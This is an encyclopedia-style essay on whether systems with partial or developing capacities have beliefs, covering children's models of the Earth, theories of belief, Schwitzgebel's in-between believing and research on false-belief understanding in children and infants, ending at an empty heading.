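# Attributing beliefs to systems with partial or developing cognitive capacities

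## Belief, capacity and the problem of partial cases

In philosophy and cognitive science, to believe something is to take it to be the case, whether or not one is thinking about it at the moment. An adult who believes that Seoul is the capital of South Korea can usually draw conclusions from that belief, act on it, explain it, and give it up if the evidence turns against it. Infants, animals, people whose memory is failing, and some artificial systems can do only some of these things, or do them unreliably. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether such systems have beliefs and, if they do, what these limitations imply.

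A child learning about the shape of the Earth is a good first case. Vosniadou (1989), in *Knowledge Acquisition in Observational Astronomy*, reported interviews with 60 American schoolchildren aged about 6 to 12. Asked what shape the Earth is, all but one of the first-graders said "round" or "a circle" and drew a circle. Yet 60% of the 6-year-olds also said that the Earth has an edge. To explain how a round Earth can have flat ground, some children said that people live on a flat floor inside it. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, called this picture the hollow sphere and interpreted it as a compromise between what adults say and how the ground looks. According to PsyBlog's *How Children Learn the Earth Isn’t Flat*, 12 out of 60 children held it.

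One of these children recites that the Earth is round, but draws people standing on a flat surface inside it. Simply saying that she believes the Earth is round seems to ignore the drawing, but simply denying it seems to ignore that she has learned something and means what she says.

### Belief, content and confidence

The content of a belief is what the person believes. Philosophers usually take contents to be propositions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains a proposition as what "snow is white" and its German translation both express. Some of the difficulty with the child may be about content. She may have an ordinary belief that adults misdescribe when they report it with the word "round". Vosniadou noticed that a 6-year-old who says "circle" could mean a ball or a flat disc.

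Credence is a person's degree of confidence that a proposition is true, usually given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and on the standard treatment should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. Phrases such as "half believes" obscure the difference between credence and partial understanding. A person who gives rain a credence of 0.5 still knows what rain is. The child may have no doubts at all about the Earth, but she doesn't fully understand what she is sure of. Even very high confidence may fall short of belief. Some philosophers find it natural to say that a lottery player with a credence of 0.9999 that her ticket will lose does not yet believe that it will, because she treats the question as open.

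Nearly every theory of belief also uses the term "disposition", which means a tendency to act, think or feel in a certain way under certain conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even while it sits in a dry packet. Similarly, people aren't thinking about most of what they believe until something reminds them of it.

Theories of belief fall roughly into three families. Representationalists, including Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that believing something means having a mental representation of it that plays the right role, which includes being available for reasoning and planning. A sentence stored in memory but never used in these ways would not qualify. To decide what the child believes, a representationalist would therefore ask what she has stored and which of her inferences draw on it.

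Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of dispositions to assent when asked, to feel surprise if it turns out false, and to rely on it in making plans. On their view, internal processes matter only because they produce this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan in the United States. He seems to believe that a field goal is worth three points, whatever is in his head.

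Interpretationists, most famously Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs if and only if attributing them makes good enough sense of its behavior or predicts it well enough. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) group this view with dispositionalism as "superficialism", because on both views systems with very different internal structures can share a belief.

### Competence and performance

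A wrong answer need not come from a missing capacity. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given test, where other demands may get in the way. Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022) demonstrated the difference clearly in *Astronomers’ representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, by giving 44 astronomers at the Paris and Toulouse observatories the questions used in research on children's understanding of the Earth. Under the original scoring, over 40% of the astronomers' answers about the Earth counted as non-scientific. Almost as many astronomers said that the Earth has an end or edge as said that it has none. When the researchers scored only each person's most scientific answers, 18 of the 42 astronomers who had made drawings were classified as having a scientific model of the Earth.

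The astronomers blamed the wording, and one pointed out that a body of finite volume does, in a sense, have an end. Wording also affects children's answers. Nobes and colleagues compared the astronomers with 6- and 7-year-olds from an earlier experiment, in which the interviewer first invited the children to imagine looking at the Earth from a spaceship window. On the four comparable questions, these children gave more scientific answers than the astronomers had given to the original version. Nobes and Panagiotaki (2009), in *Mental models or methodological artefacts*, had already given the task to 484 adults, and many of those who took the original version answered exactly as the supposedly naive children had.

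This result casts doubt on the questionnaire, but it is less clear what it implies about any particular child. None of the astronomers was classified as having a flat, hollow or double Earth model; those who missed the scientific category were classified as "mixed". So in this sample, confusing questions did not produce the whole hollow-sphere pattern. Only 54% of the children who heard the clearer questions were classified as having the scientific model, so the others may have real gaps in understanding, or the scoring may still be too strict. Nobes and colleagues favour the view that young children hold unconnected fragments of knowledge until the scientific picture comes together, and they cite a statistical reanalysis that found no sign of coherent naive models. Vosniadou and Brewer think the children have a coherent but incorrect picture. On either account, some children have grasped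 part of the idea, which is enough to raise the philosophical problem.

### Where the incompleteness lies

A system has partial mastery of a capacity when it can exercise that capacity in fewer situations than a full possessor can, or less reliably. The capacity for belief can be incomplete in three ways, and much confusion comes from conflating them.

A case can be partial with respect to just one belief. The hollow-Earth child has many ordinary beliefs about her house, her lunch and her brother, and only her relation to one proposition is in doubt. Robert Stalnaker, borrowing an example from Dennett, described a small child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" with hardly any understanding and years later understands it fully. The example gives no reason to doubt that the child has beliefs.

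With other systems, it is unclear whether they can have beliefs at all. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. Dretske allowed that the magnets represent the direction of safer water, but denied that the bacteria have full-fledged beliefs, because they lack an integrated set of such representations and cannot learn by association. Newborns and dogs are far richer cases, but the same question arises about them. Mandelbaum and Ballarini also discuss artificial systems. Earlier writers mostly attributed beliefs to thermostats and chess computers only on strongly dispositionalist theories, or in a derivative sense, and Mandelbaum and Ballarini think that large language models make this restriction harder to defend.

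A system may also have only part of a capacity that supports belief, such as language, the possession of concepts, or deliberation, which is weighing reasons to settle what to believe or do. A dog barking up a tree after a squirrel may not know that trees have roots or need water, in which case it has at most part of the human concept of a tree. Whether this counts against the dog's believing that the squirrel is up the tree depends on how much of the concept that belief requires. Davidson thought that belief requires language, which would mean that dogs have no beliefs.

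A shortfall in one of these areas does not automatically extend to the others. A woman with dementia who can no longer say what year it is has perhaps lost one belief, but she may still form beliefs about the cup of tea in front of her and act on them. Concluding that a creature without language has no beliefs requires a further argument that belief depends on language.

### The argument from incomplete capacity

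The reasoning that leads from partial mastery to a denial of belief has a simple shape.

1. Believing requires certain capacities, for instance the capacity to draw inferences and to revise one's view when the evidence changes.
2. This system has those capacities only in part.
3. So this system does not believe.

A narrower version of the argument, about a single belief, is that believing the Earth is round requires being able to work out certain consequences, and this child can work out only a few of them, so she does not believe it.

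The conclusion does not follow as it stands, because someone can have a capacity in part and still have it, as a partially sighted person can see. The argument needs a further premise, that having the capacities in part does not amount to having them in the sense that belief requires. Any defence of that premise must avoid ruling out ordinary adults, who overlook consequences of what they believe. On some models of memory, which Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe, people store beliefs in separate fragments, so that a change to one leaves closely related ones as they were. A person with no knowledge of chemistry can apparently believe that boron is an element while knowing almost nothing else about boron. A defender can reply that adults meet a threshold that infants or machines do not, but must then explain where the threshold is and why it is there. If, on the other hand, any fragment of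 the relevant capacities were enough for belief, it would be hard to explain why the magnetic bacteria do not have beliefs.

Five answers are open.

One can hold that a system has beliefs only once its capacities reach a certain threshold. This keeps belief all or nothing while allowing the underlying capacities to vary. Two people who accept this view can still disagree about whether any given infant has beliefs. Dretske thought that a system needs a rich enough set of representations before it has beliefs, but he regarded the question of exactly how rich as merely terminological.

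Others let belief itself come in degrees. Stalnaker was willing to say that the child in his example "sort of" or "half" believes that her father is a doctor. On his theory, to believe something is to rule out the possibilities in which it is false. The small child can rule out some of the possibilities in which her father is not a doctor, but not yet the rest, and she excludes more as she learns. This kind of degree differs from credence because it does not depend on how confident she is.

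A third answer is that the case is indeterminate. Dennett and Davidson both accept that two incompatible interpretations of a person can be equally good, and that if only one of the interpretations attributes a certain belief, there may be no fact about whether the person has it. Schwitzgebel (1999) comes close to this view in *Gradual Belief Change in Children*, where he argues that children must often be "in between" understanding and failing to understand.

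The system may instead be in a simpler state that should not be called belief. Tamar Gendler proposed the name "alief" for automatic reactions that do not respond to evidence, such as a bias that persists in someone who sincerely rejects it. Critics have disputed whether explaining these reactions requires a new kind of state. Similarly, one could say that the hollow-Earth child believes "the Earth is round" is the correct thing to say, but does not yet have the belief about the planet's shape that those words express. This seems right for some children, but it is less convincing for a child who has turned the sentence into a picture with people inside the Earth, since she has clearly done more than memorise it.

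Finally, one can reject the first premise and deny that belief requires the capacity in question. Mandelbaum and Ballarini point out that most current theories leave room for belief without language. An animal might be disposed to act as though there were food behind a screen, or might represent the food in some inner code, without speaking a natural language. If so, an animal's lack of language is not evidence that it has no beliefs.

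A theorist can consistently hold that the general capacity for belief requires crossing a threshold and that a child's grasp of one difficult proposition comes in degrees.

### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

Doubt about whether a system believes something can have two different sources, and mixed test results look much the same in either case. Sometimes there is a fact about what the system believes, but observers cannot discover it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. He believes this even though his neighbours may have no idea. Similarly, the astronomers' scores were mixed, but nobody thinks it is unsettled whether they believe the Earth is round.

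The claim that there is no fact is much stronger. It means that someone who knew everything relevant about the child, including how she would answer every well-worded question and what she would do in every situation, would still find neither "she believes it" nor "she does not" correct. A researcher whose credence is 0.5 that the child believes the Earth is round has not made this claim, and may think there is a definite answer but be unable to tell which it is.

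In practice, we can tell the two apart by improving the evidence and seeing whether the doubt shrinks, as it did for many children when the questions were reworded. Where doubt remains, the next step depends on one's theory of belief. A dispositionalist thinks that once all the child's dispositions are known, including her private feelings and silent inferences, there is nothing left to discover about what she believes, even if the pattern is mixed. A representationalist who knows the same pattern can still ask what the child has stored and how her mind uses it.

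## States between believing and not believing

In 1949 the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells himself and others that it is thin, agrees when they say so, objects when they deny it, and draws conclusions from it. He also skates carefully, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other people. On Ryle's view, to believe that the ice is thin is to be prone to all of these reactions. He did not single out one as the belief and treat the rest as symptoms. His view leaves open what to say about a skater who is prone to only half of them.

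The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls the skater's condition "in-between believing". The person has some but not all of the dispositions typical of a belief, so neither "he believes it" nor "he doesn't" is quite accurate.

### The dispositional stereotype

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) starts from the idea of a stereotype, the cluster of properties people readily associate with a kind of thing. The stereotypical tiger has stripes and four legs, but a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. Some stereotypes consist entirely of dispositions. A hot-tempered person snaps at small provocations and stays angry long after a quarrel, and being hot-tempered is just fitting that description well enough. Schwitzgebel thinks belief works in much the same way.

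His standard example is Joe, who believes that there is beer in his fridge. Some of the dispositions that go with this belief are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when he wants a beer and saying there is some if a friend asks. Others are experiential (Schwitzgebel's word is "phenomenal"), such as the surprise Joe would feel on finding the shelf empty. The rest are cognitive, meaning that they lead to further mental states. For instance, Joe tends to conclude that there is beer in the house. Nobody could finish a list of these dispositions, but people don't need one in advance. Those who have never wondered whether Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard can still work out how someone who believed it would act.

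Schwitzgebel's account differs from behaviourism in its experiential and cognitive parts. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that have beliefs about the weather but are built so that they can never act on them. A theory based only on outward behaviour would imply that they have no beliefs. Schwitzgebel can grant them beliefs because they still feel surprise at sudden rain and draw conclusions from dark clouds.

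On his definition, to believe something is to match the stereotype for that belief "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". No single disposition in the stereotype is necessary or sufficient. Even a feeling of inward assent is not sufficient, since people sometimes feel it about sentences they do not understand. Calling someone a believer is always accurate if she has all the dispositions and never accurate if she has none. In between, it becomes more apt as she has more of them and as the ones she has are more central to the stereotype.

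Whether it is appropriate to say that someone believes something depends on why the question is being asked. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, compares belief to the stability of his computer, which rarely crashes except after a print job. He could call it stable if his son wanted to play games on it, and unstable if a friend wanted to print a dissertation. Someone who wants to describe it fully should drop both words and explain when it crashes.

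### Which failures count

People often fail to act on their beliefs, so the account needs a way to decide which failures count against a belief. Joe may believe he has beer but not offer it to a guest because he is stingy or asleep, or not mention it because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel calls these deviations excused, and they do not count against Joe's belief. The dispositions in a stereotype hold only when other things are equal, just as a river erodes the outside of a bend only if it isn't frozen. But if Joe tells a guest there is no beer, and he is not lying, under threat or mishearing the question, then the deviation is not excused, and the natural conclusion is that he doesn't realise the beer is there.

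Schwitzgebel judges whether to excuse a failure to behave as expected mostly by how wide a range of situations it would affect and how much those situations matter. If Joe says nothing because he doesn't understand his guest's language, he will still go to the fridge when he is thirsty, but if he sincerely denies having beer, he will probably also go out to buy some. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can turn this test into an exact rule, though he later added a rough limit, which rules out any excuse that would make the generalisation useless. Without some such limit, one could defend any attribution of belief by excusing every failure.

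Schwitzgebel treats physical incapacity as a complete excuse for not acting on a belief, so a person who cannot speak is no less of a believer for not saying what she believes. He thinks ignorance of related topics, distraction and poor reasoning excuse a failure only in part. Suppose Joe knows his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a kind of beer. Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that Joe believes there is beer in his fridge or that he doesn't. This distinction between full and partial excuses matters for infants, patients and animals. An infant who doesn't reach for a hidden toy because she can't control her arms has a full excuse, but an infant who never concludes that the toy is behind the screen has at best a partial one.

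Performance failures, in the sense of the previous section, are thus excused deviations. Two psychologists who disagree about whether an infant has a belief will probably also disagree about which of her failures to excuse, and the definition will not settle the matter. They can, however, vary the task and see which versions she still fails. If she succeeds as soon as the task no longer requires reaching, the case for excusing the failure is strong.

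Schwitzgebel also separates belief from knowledge. Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his route to work will be closed for a month, but he drives to it anyway on the next two mornings. In Schwitzgebel's view, Ben knows all along that the bridge is closed, because knowing involves a capacity and Ben could have produced the information, whereas believing involves a tendency and Ben's tendencies are mixed. Most epistemologists would reject this, since they hold that knowing something requires believing it. If Schwitzgebel is right, however, showing that a system can get an answer right is not enough to show that it believes the answer.

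### Ellen, Geraldine and the Pilgrims

Ellen studied Spanish for four years at school. When asked whether all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, she sincerely says yes. She has also come across nouns such as "anarquista", which are masculine when they refer to a man, and she uses them correctly. So she is disposed to assent to the rule and usually to speak in accordance with it, but not to apply it to nouns ending in "ista". If one of these came to mind, she would withdraw her assent, but usually none does. Someone who wants to know which side she would take in a debate can reasonably say that she believes the rule, but that description would mislead someone who wants to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation.

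Geraldine's teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. She usually denies it, even to herself, and she is sincere when she defends him to her husband. Over lunch she criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs and insists that Adam has no such problem. Yet she is afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she sees through his denials, and in a certain mood she would tell her therapist that he smokes. Her statements conflict with each other, so it would be wrong to say that she denies in words what she believes in her feelings. Her behaviour, experience and reasoning are all divided.

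The third example is a child who reads, while studying for a test, that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620. She remembers this, but she isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. She can give the date and will agree with the sentence when she hears it, but she will not conclude that Europeans landed there in 1620, and she may picture the wrong people when she imagines the landing. "She believes it" is an adequate description in a conversation about her likely score on a quiz about dates, but not in one about what she understands of American history. Schwitzgebel adds that her state of mind is the same in both conversations and only the best short description of it changes.

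### Why confidence does not measure the same thing

Schwitzgebel thinks that treating Ellen and Geraldine as ordinarily uncertain, with a credence of about 0.6, misdescribes them. When Joe is only fairly sure that he has beer, his relevant dispositions all weaken together: he hedges, he is less surprised if the fridge is empty, and he tells his guest "let me check". Ellen and Geraldine do not hedge. Each is quite confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others.

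Forgetting produces a similar pattern. Schwitzgebel was gradually forgetting an old telephone number. He could once recite it easily, but later he needed a prompt, and he expected that eventually he would only be able to pick it out from a list. At an intermediate stage, he might be certain of the number with one prompt and unable to recall it with another, so a single level of confidence that declines smoothly over the years would not describe his state at any point.

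Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, replies that a person's credence can depend on her circumstances. Someone can consistently have a degree of belief of 0 in a proposition given some background information and 1 given different background information. On this view, Ellen's credence in the rule is close to 1 when she has no counterexample in mind and close to 0 when she is thinking of "anarquista", so no third state between believing and not believing is needed. Where mood rather than information causes the change, Rowbottom concludes that credences can be very unstable, and suggests that in-between believing may be a credence that is highly sensitive to context.

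This proposal fits Ellen fairly well, depending on how one understands "background information". She has known the word "anarquista" all along, so remembering it does not change her total information. B therefore has to stand for what she has called to mind, which makes the proposal less like the standard theory of credence and more like a description of how she reacts under various conditions.

Schwitzgebel objects that shifting credences leave out the person's overall attitude. His example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but consistently rates her black students lower in her spontaneous judgments. Shifting credences don't settle what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. A credence that changes only between situations also can't capture two opposed reactions in the same situation,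 such as undervaluing a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion. Rowbottom could reply to the lawn case by treating the full list of Juliet's credences across contexts as her overall attitude. That attitude would then be a pattern of tendencies, which is close to what Schwitzgebel proposed.

The Pilgrims child is harder for Rowbottom to explain. She may be steadily and completely confident in the proposition, in which case there is no fluctuation to describe. One could list her credences in related propositions, such as a middling credence that the people who landed were Europeans. That list would show gaps in her knowledge, but not how well she understands the proposition she is sure of.

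Rowbottom also attacks the dispositional account directly. A skater might shudder and keep clear of the thin ice but warn nobody, because he would enjoy watching somebody fall through. His dispositions are mixed, yet he is plainly sure that the ice is thin. Rowbottom accepts that Schwitzgebel's discussion of excuses partly answers this objection. Excuses also help with another of his examples, a student who knows his neighbour's name but could not produce it when blind drunk. The student can recall the name once he sobers up, unlike someone who has forgotten it over forty years.

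Rowbottom also objects that nobody can measure what proportion of the dispositions a person has if the list of them is endless. This seems correct. Schwitzgebel can still say that Joe fits the stereotype better than the Pilgrims child fits hers, but he cannot calculate how much of a belief she has.

### What lies underneath the dispositions

Listing Geraldine's dispositions does not explain why she has them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Against dispositionalism* that mental representations must explain them, and that beliefs are therefore relations to those representations rather than patterns of dispositions.

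Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main argument against dispositionalism is that a disposition alone does not cause behavior. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and Joe's tendency to go to the fridge will not move him until some mental event triggers it. A dispositionalist may answer that the real cause is whatever state underlies the tendency, as the structure of salt underlies its solubility. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum then ask what kind of state this is. If it is neural, they think the answer is unlikely to succeed, because no type of brain state corresponds to a given belief across different people. If it is psychological, the obvious candidates are mental representations, and the dispositionalist has conceded the argument. The dispositionalist also cannot claim that beliefs have no effects, because Schwitzgebel counts drawing conclusions among a believer's dispositions, and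 when someone infers a conclusion from two beliefs, those beliefs cause a third.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum support this with an old experiment on sorting cards. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs work faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute the difference to the second group representing the task with negations, which take longer to process. A dispositionalist who says that the second group is disposed to sort slowly is only restating the result.

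Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain mixed cases by where the mind stores its representations. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that the nearby railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. He could hold all three beliefs because he never brought them together. On this view, Geraldine likewise stores the belief that Adam smokes and the belief that he doesn't in separate fragments of memory, and different situations activate different fragments. She believes both while she is busy at work. They also explain why she criticises her friend at lunch. Psychologists have found that people confronted with a conflict between their beliefs feel discomfort and reduce it in the easiest way available, and Geraldine does so by condemning another parent. Geraldine is an invented character, so this shows only that their theory can accommodate her, and the research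 on real people is stronger evidence.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat fading memories differently, by separating failures of storage from failures of access. A man who picks an old friend's name out of a list but cannot recall it unaided still has the name stored. Further tests could show which cues help him retrieve it. In their view, Schwitzgebel's example seems undecidable only because he leaves out these details.

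In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) think that Schwitzgebel has grouped together conditions with different causes. The person who forgets a name has trouble accessing it. A man who feels certain of God in church and argues against religion in seminars has conflicting beliefs. Ben and Juliet have a conscious belief that conflicts with information available only to a less conscious part of the mind, much as some people with damage to the visual cortex can walk around obstacles they say they cannot see. Describing all these people as partly matching the stereotype hides the differences between them.

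Moore and Botterill also argue that the mind stores beliefs in several formats. A taxi driver's knowledge of London is probably more like a map than a set of sentences. Recognising a friend's face requires something like an image, since any verbal description would fit many other people, and knowing what rosemary smells like is different from both. Information in one format may not be available to processes that use another, and some formats may fade sooner than others. On this view, we should expect mixed behaviour. A person can find her way somewhere without being able to give directions, and animals and infants can have beliefs much like those of adults without being capable of beliefs that need language.

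This seems an improvement on the view that a belief is a stored sentence, and it explains why failing at one kind of task need not mean failing at others. But it doesn't show that every case involves mixed formats. The Pilgrims child lacks information about who the Pilgrims were, and storing the date in another format would not supply it.

Their remaining objection is that most beliefs have no stereotype. What people do with a belief depends on what else they want and think. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 in the morning may go back to sleep or leap out of bed, and someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will ordinarily do nothing about it. The belief that there is beer in the fridge seems to have a stereotype only because so many people like beer. In a household that forbade alcohol, the same belief might lead someone to throw the beer out.

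### The dispositionalist reply

Schwitzgebel never claimed that a belief produces behaviour by itself. Joe is disposed to go to the fridge if he wants a beer, and Schwitzgebel can include as many such conditions as he likes because he is not trying to define beliefs without mentioning other mental states. Moore and Botterill think the resulting list would be hopelessly long, which is a fair complaint against anyone who hopes to write it out, but Schwitzgebel does not. The belief in the Napoleon example also seems to involve more dispositions once cognitive ones are included. Someone with that belief will infer that Napoleon did not die in Paris, and would be surprised by a plaque there marking the place of his death.

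The demand for causes is harder to answer, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum note that Schwitzgebel has admitted to being unsure what to say about it. His best reply is that explaining a pattern and saying what counts as having it are separate tasks. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) illustrates this with Andi, who has the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in whatever part of her mind is supposed to hold beliefs. But she would guess that newborn giraffes are no more than three feet tall, she assumes that any giraffe as tall as a man is not a newborn, and she would be astonished if a zookeeper corrected her. It seems very odd to say that she believes the stored sentence. A representationalist can agree, because the sentence isn't playing the right role in her thinking. But then storing the sentence isn't enough for belief, and the representationalist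 still has to say how much of that role it must play, which was the original question.

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel adds that representationalists commit themselves to details of how the mind works that nobody has discovered. When someone gets up to fetch a beer, does she act on a representation that there is beer in the fridge, in the fridge door, or in the usual place? If she believes that there are eight planets, has she separately stored the belief that there are fewer than nine? Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat the second question as one for experiments. They expect people to confirm a stored belief faster than one they have to infer, other things being equal. This is a reasonable research programme, although they acknowledge that other things often aren't equal.

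The two sides have moved somewhat closer. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel argued that representationalists should accept in-between cases too, because a representation can play only part of a belief's role. Moore and Botterill accept this. They think there may be no definite answer about what a person "really believes" even when there are definite facts about what she has stored and which processes can use it. *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) allows scientists to construct the stereotype for a belief, which would leave room for surprising results such as those on conflicting beliefs.

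Philosophers still disagree about how to describe Geraldine. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that she believes both that Adam smokes and that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel thinks this makes no more sense than calling his computer both reliable and unreliable, unless one says in which respects, and he thinks that doing so already gives the in-between description. The causal story is likely to be more useful to someone trying to change Geraldine's mind, but a list of her tendencies would be enough for her husband, who wants to know what to expect from her tonight.

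### Mixed beliefs and mixed characters

Schwitzgebel compares having a belief to having a personality trait such as extraversion, since both require fitting a dispositional stereotype well enough. But plenty of people enjoy parties and hate meeting strangers, and nobody thinks they are making a mistake, whereas Geraldine seems to be making one. If believing and being extraverted are the same kind of thing, why should a mixture of dispositions be a fault in one and not in the other?

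Schwitzgebel answers partly that stereotypes for beliefs capture how people ought to think as well as how they usually do. If Ellen reasoned the matter through, she would give up the rule about Spanish nouns. He also thinks the contrast is less sharp than it looks, since we would be puzzled by someone who loved ice cream on some days and detested it on others for no reason. His practical explanation, which seems to be the most important point, is that having beliefs is valuable for keeping track of one's surroundings and acting accordingly. Adam either smokes or he doesn't, so some of Geraldine's dispositions are bound to mislead her, whereas no fact about the world makes either half of a mixed personality wrong.

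Schwitzgebel suggests that a mixed state looks irrational roughly to the extent that the person could correct it by simple reflection. Ellen could correct hers this way because she already knows the counterexamples. The Pilgrims child could not, because reflection would not tell her who the Pilgrims were. She has something to learn, but she has not reasoned badly. Ellen is also a learner, since she is still learning Spanish, so being a learner does not explain the difference between them.

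The hollow-Earth child from the previous section may have reasoned fairly well, given what she had to reconcile. She falls short of the adult stereotype for believing that the Earth is round in several ways, but she may almost perfectly match the stereotype for believing that it is a hollow ball with a floor.

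## How children come to understand by stages

A child who pictures a hollow Earth at six will probably describe the planet correctly at twelve. In *Gradual Belief Change in Children*, Schwitzgebel argued from cases like this that major cognitive developments are unlikely to happen instantaneously, so in-between periods must be common. He complained that psychologists had largely ignored these periods when studying how children learn that other people can have mistaken beliefs and that objects still exist when out of sight.

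This reasoning alone doesn't establish much. A development that takes time could consist of many small steps, each all or nothing. A child could also pass through the intermediate period so quickly that how we describe it doesn't matter. Experiments have to show how long that period lasts and what children can do during it.

### How to read an inconsistent child

Suppose a girl of three and a half gets a question right on Monday and a very similar one wrong on Thursday. Psychologists who rely on the distinction between competence and performance will assume that she either understands or doesn't. Perhaps she does and the wording confused her on Thursday, or perhaps she doesn't and was lucky on Monday. Contextualists think that a child only ever understands in a particular setting. She can answer when the story is about her brother and a biscuit but not when a stranger uses puppets, and for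 them there is no further question about whether she "really" understands. Schwitzgebel compares both views with his own, which he takes from Ryle. He thinks the general question makes sense, but the answer may be that she partly understands, because she fits only part of the dispositional stereotype.

He and the competence theorist can agree about many failures, because both excuse a child who didn't hear the question. They disagree about failures that continue after the tester has removed every obvious obstacle. His disagreement with the contextualist is less about the child than about whether a summary of her tendencies is useful, and a teacher deciding what to do next usually needs one.

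Experiments can help decide between these readings. If a test masks a full ability, then removing the demand that masks it should let nearly every child succeed, and adding that demand should make older children fail. If children are acquiring several separate abilities, a child should consistently succeed at one kind of task and fail at another. If a child's understanding is graded, the child should perform unreliably on a single kind of task, and small changes in difficulty should produce small changes in success.

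### Other people's mistakes

*Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words* describes the standard false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out to play. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. A child who understands that Sally is mistaken should choose the basket. About 20 to 30% of three-year-olds do so, compared with roughly 80% of five-year-olds.

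Wellman (2016), in *Social Cognition and Education*, summarised meta-analyses covering more than 250 studies and 7,000 children. The timetable varies between countries, but children everywhere move from mostly wrong answers to mostly right ones. The younger children consistently say that Sally will look where the marble really is, so they are not guessing. They seem to have a definite but mistaken way of predicting what people do.

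The task tests whether a child understands belief, not whether she has any beliefs, although some philosophers think a creature cannot have beliefs without the concept of belief. A three-year-old who fails the task plainly believes the marble is in the box, but it is much less clear whether she could believe that Sally thinks it is in the basket.

#### Infants who look longer

In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds seemed to understand false beliefs. The infants watched a woman hide a toy in a green box. In one version, the toy moved to a yellow box while she was away. When she came back, the infants looked longer if she reached into the yellow box, where the toy was, than if she reached into the green one. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants expected her to act on her mistaken belief.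 Leslie, who had long argued that the mind contains a specialised mechanism for understanding mental states, took the result as dramatic support. If he is right, three-year-olds already have the concept, but the spoken task keeps them from showing it.

The infant findings now look much less secure. Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer (2022), in *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs*, point out that many of the infant studies have not replicated, and they cite three groups of researchers who tried and failed. Researchers also disagree about whether infants' looking predicts what they do later. A German team found that children who looked ahead to the right place at 18 months did better on false-belief tasks at four. *Testing the stability of theory of mind* describes a study closely modelled on the German work that used looking times of the kind Onishi and Baillargeon measured and found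 no such continuity. One null result could come from a noisy measure, but if the ability were complete in infancy, infants' looking times ought to show some relation to their later performance.

Even a solid-looking result would leave open whether the infant believes anything about the woman. The processes that let us tell "b" from "p" are sensitive to differences of a few hundredths of a second, and nobody thinks we therefore have beliefs about those intervals. An infant's visual system might similarly register where the woman last saw the toy but make that information available only for directing the infant's gaze. To show a belief, researchers would need to find the same information guiding other things the infant does.

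Some experiments on helping come closer to this. David Buttelmann and colleagues let 18-month-olds watch an adult put an object in a box. Someone then moved the object to another box, with or without the adult seeing. When the adult struggled to open the first box, now empty, infants tended to help him open it if he had seen the move, but to fetch the object from the other box if he had not. According to Moll and colleagues, other teams have partly replicated this result, and one has failed to replicate it.

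Moll and colleagues think children understand beliefs practically before they understand them theoretically. When a toddler is doing something with someone who is mistaken, she can respond appropriately to him. At four or five, she becomes able to step back, compare his view with how things are, and state what he will do. Moll and colleagues distinguish anticipating, which is getting ready for what someone is about to do, from predicting, which is judging in advance what they will do. On this account, the toddler lacks an ability the older child has, not just the words to express what she understands.

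*Three-year-olds' theories of mind are symbolic but of low complexity* (Halford and Andrews, 2014) describes an experiment in which Marjorie Rhodes and Amanda Brandone found a similar division among three-year-olds. An adult saw a toy go into one hiding place, then either saw or missed its move to another. Some children had to open the door she would use to get it, and others had to say where she thought it was. The children who opened a door did better than chance in both cases, but those who answered in words did so only when she had seen the move. Separate abilities would explain this result, but opening a door may also simply be easier than answering a question.

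#### What happens when the task gets easier

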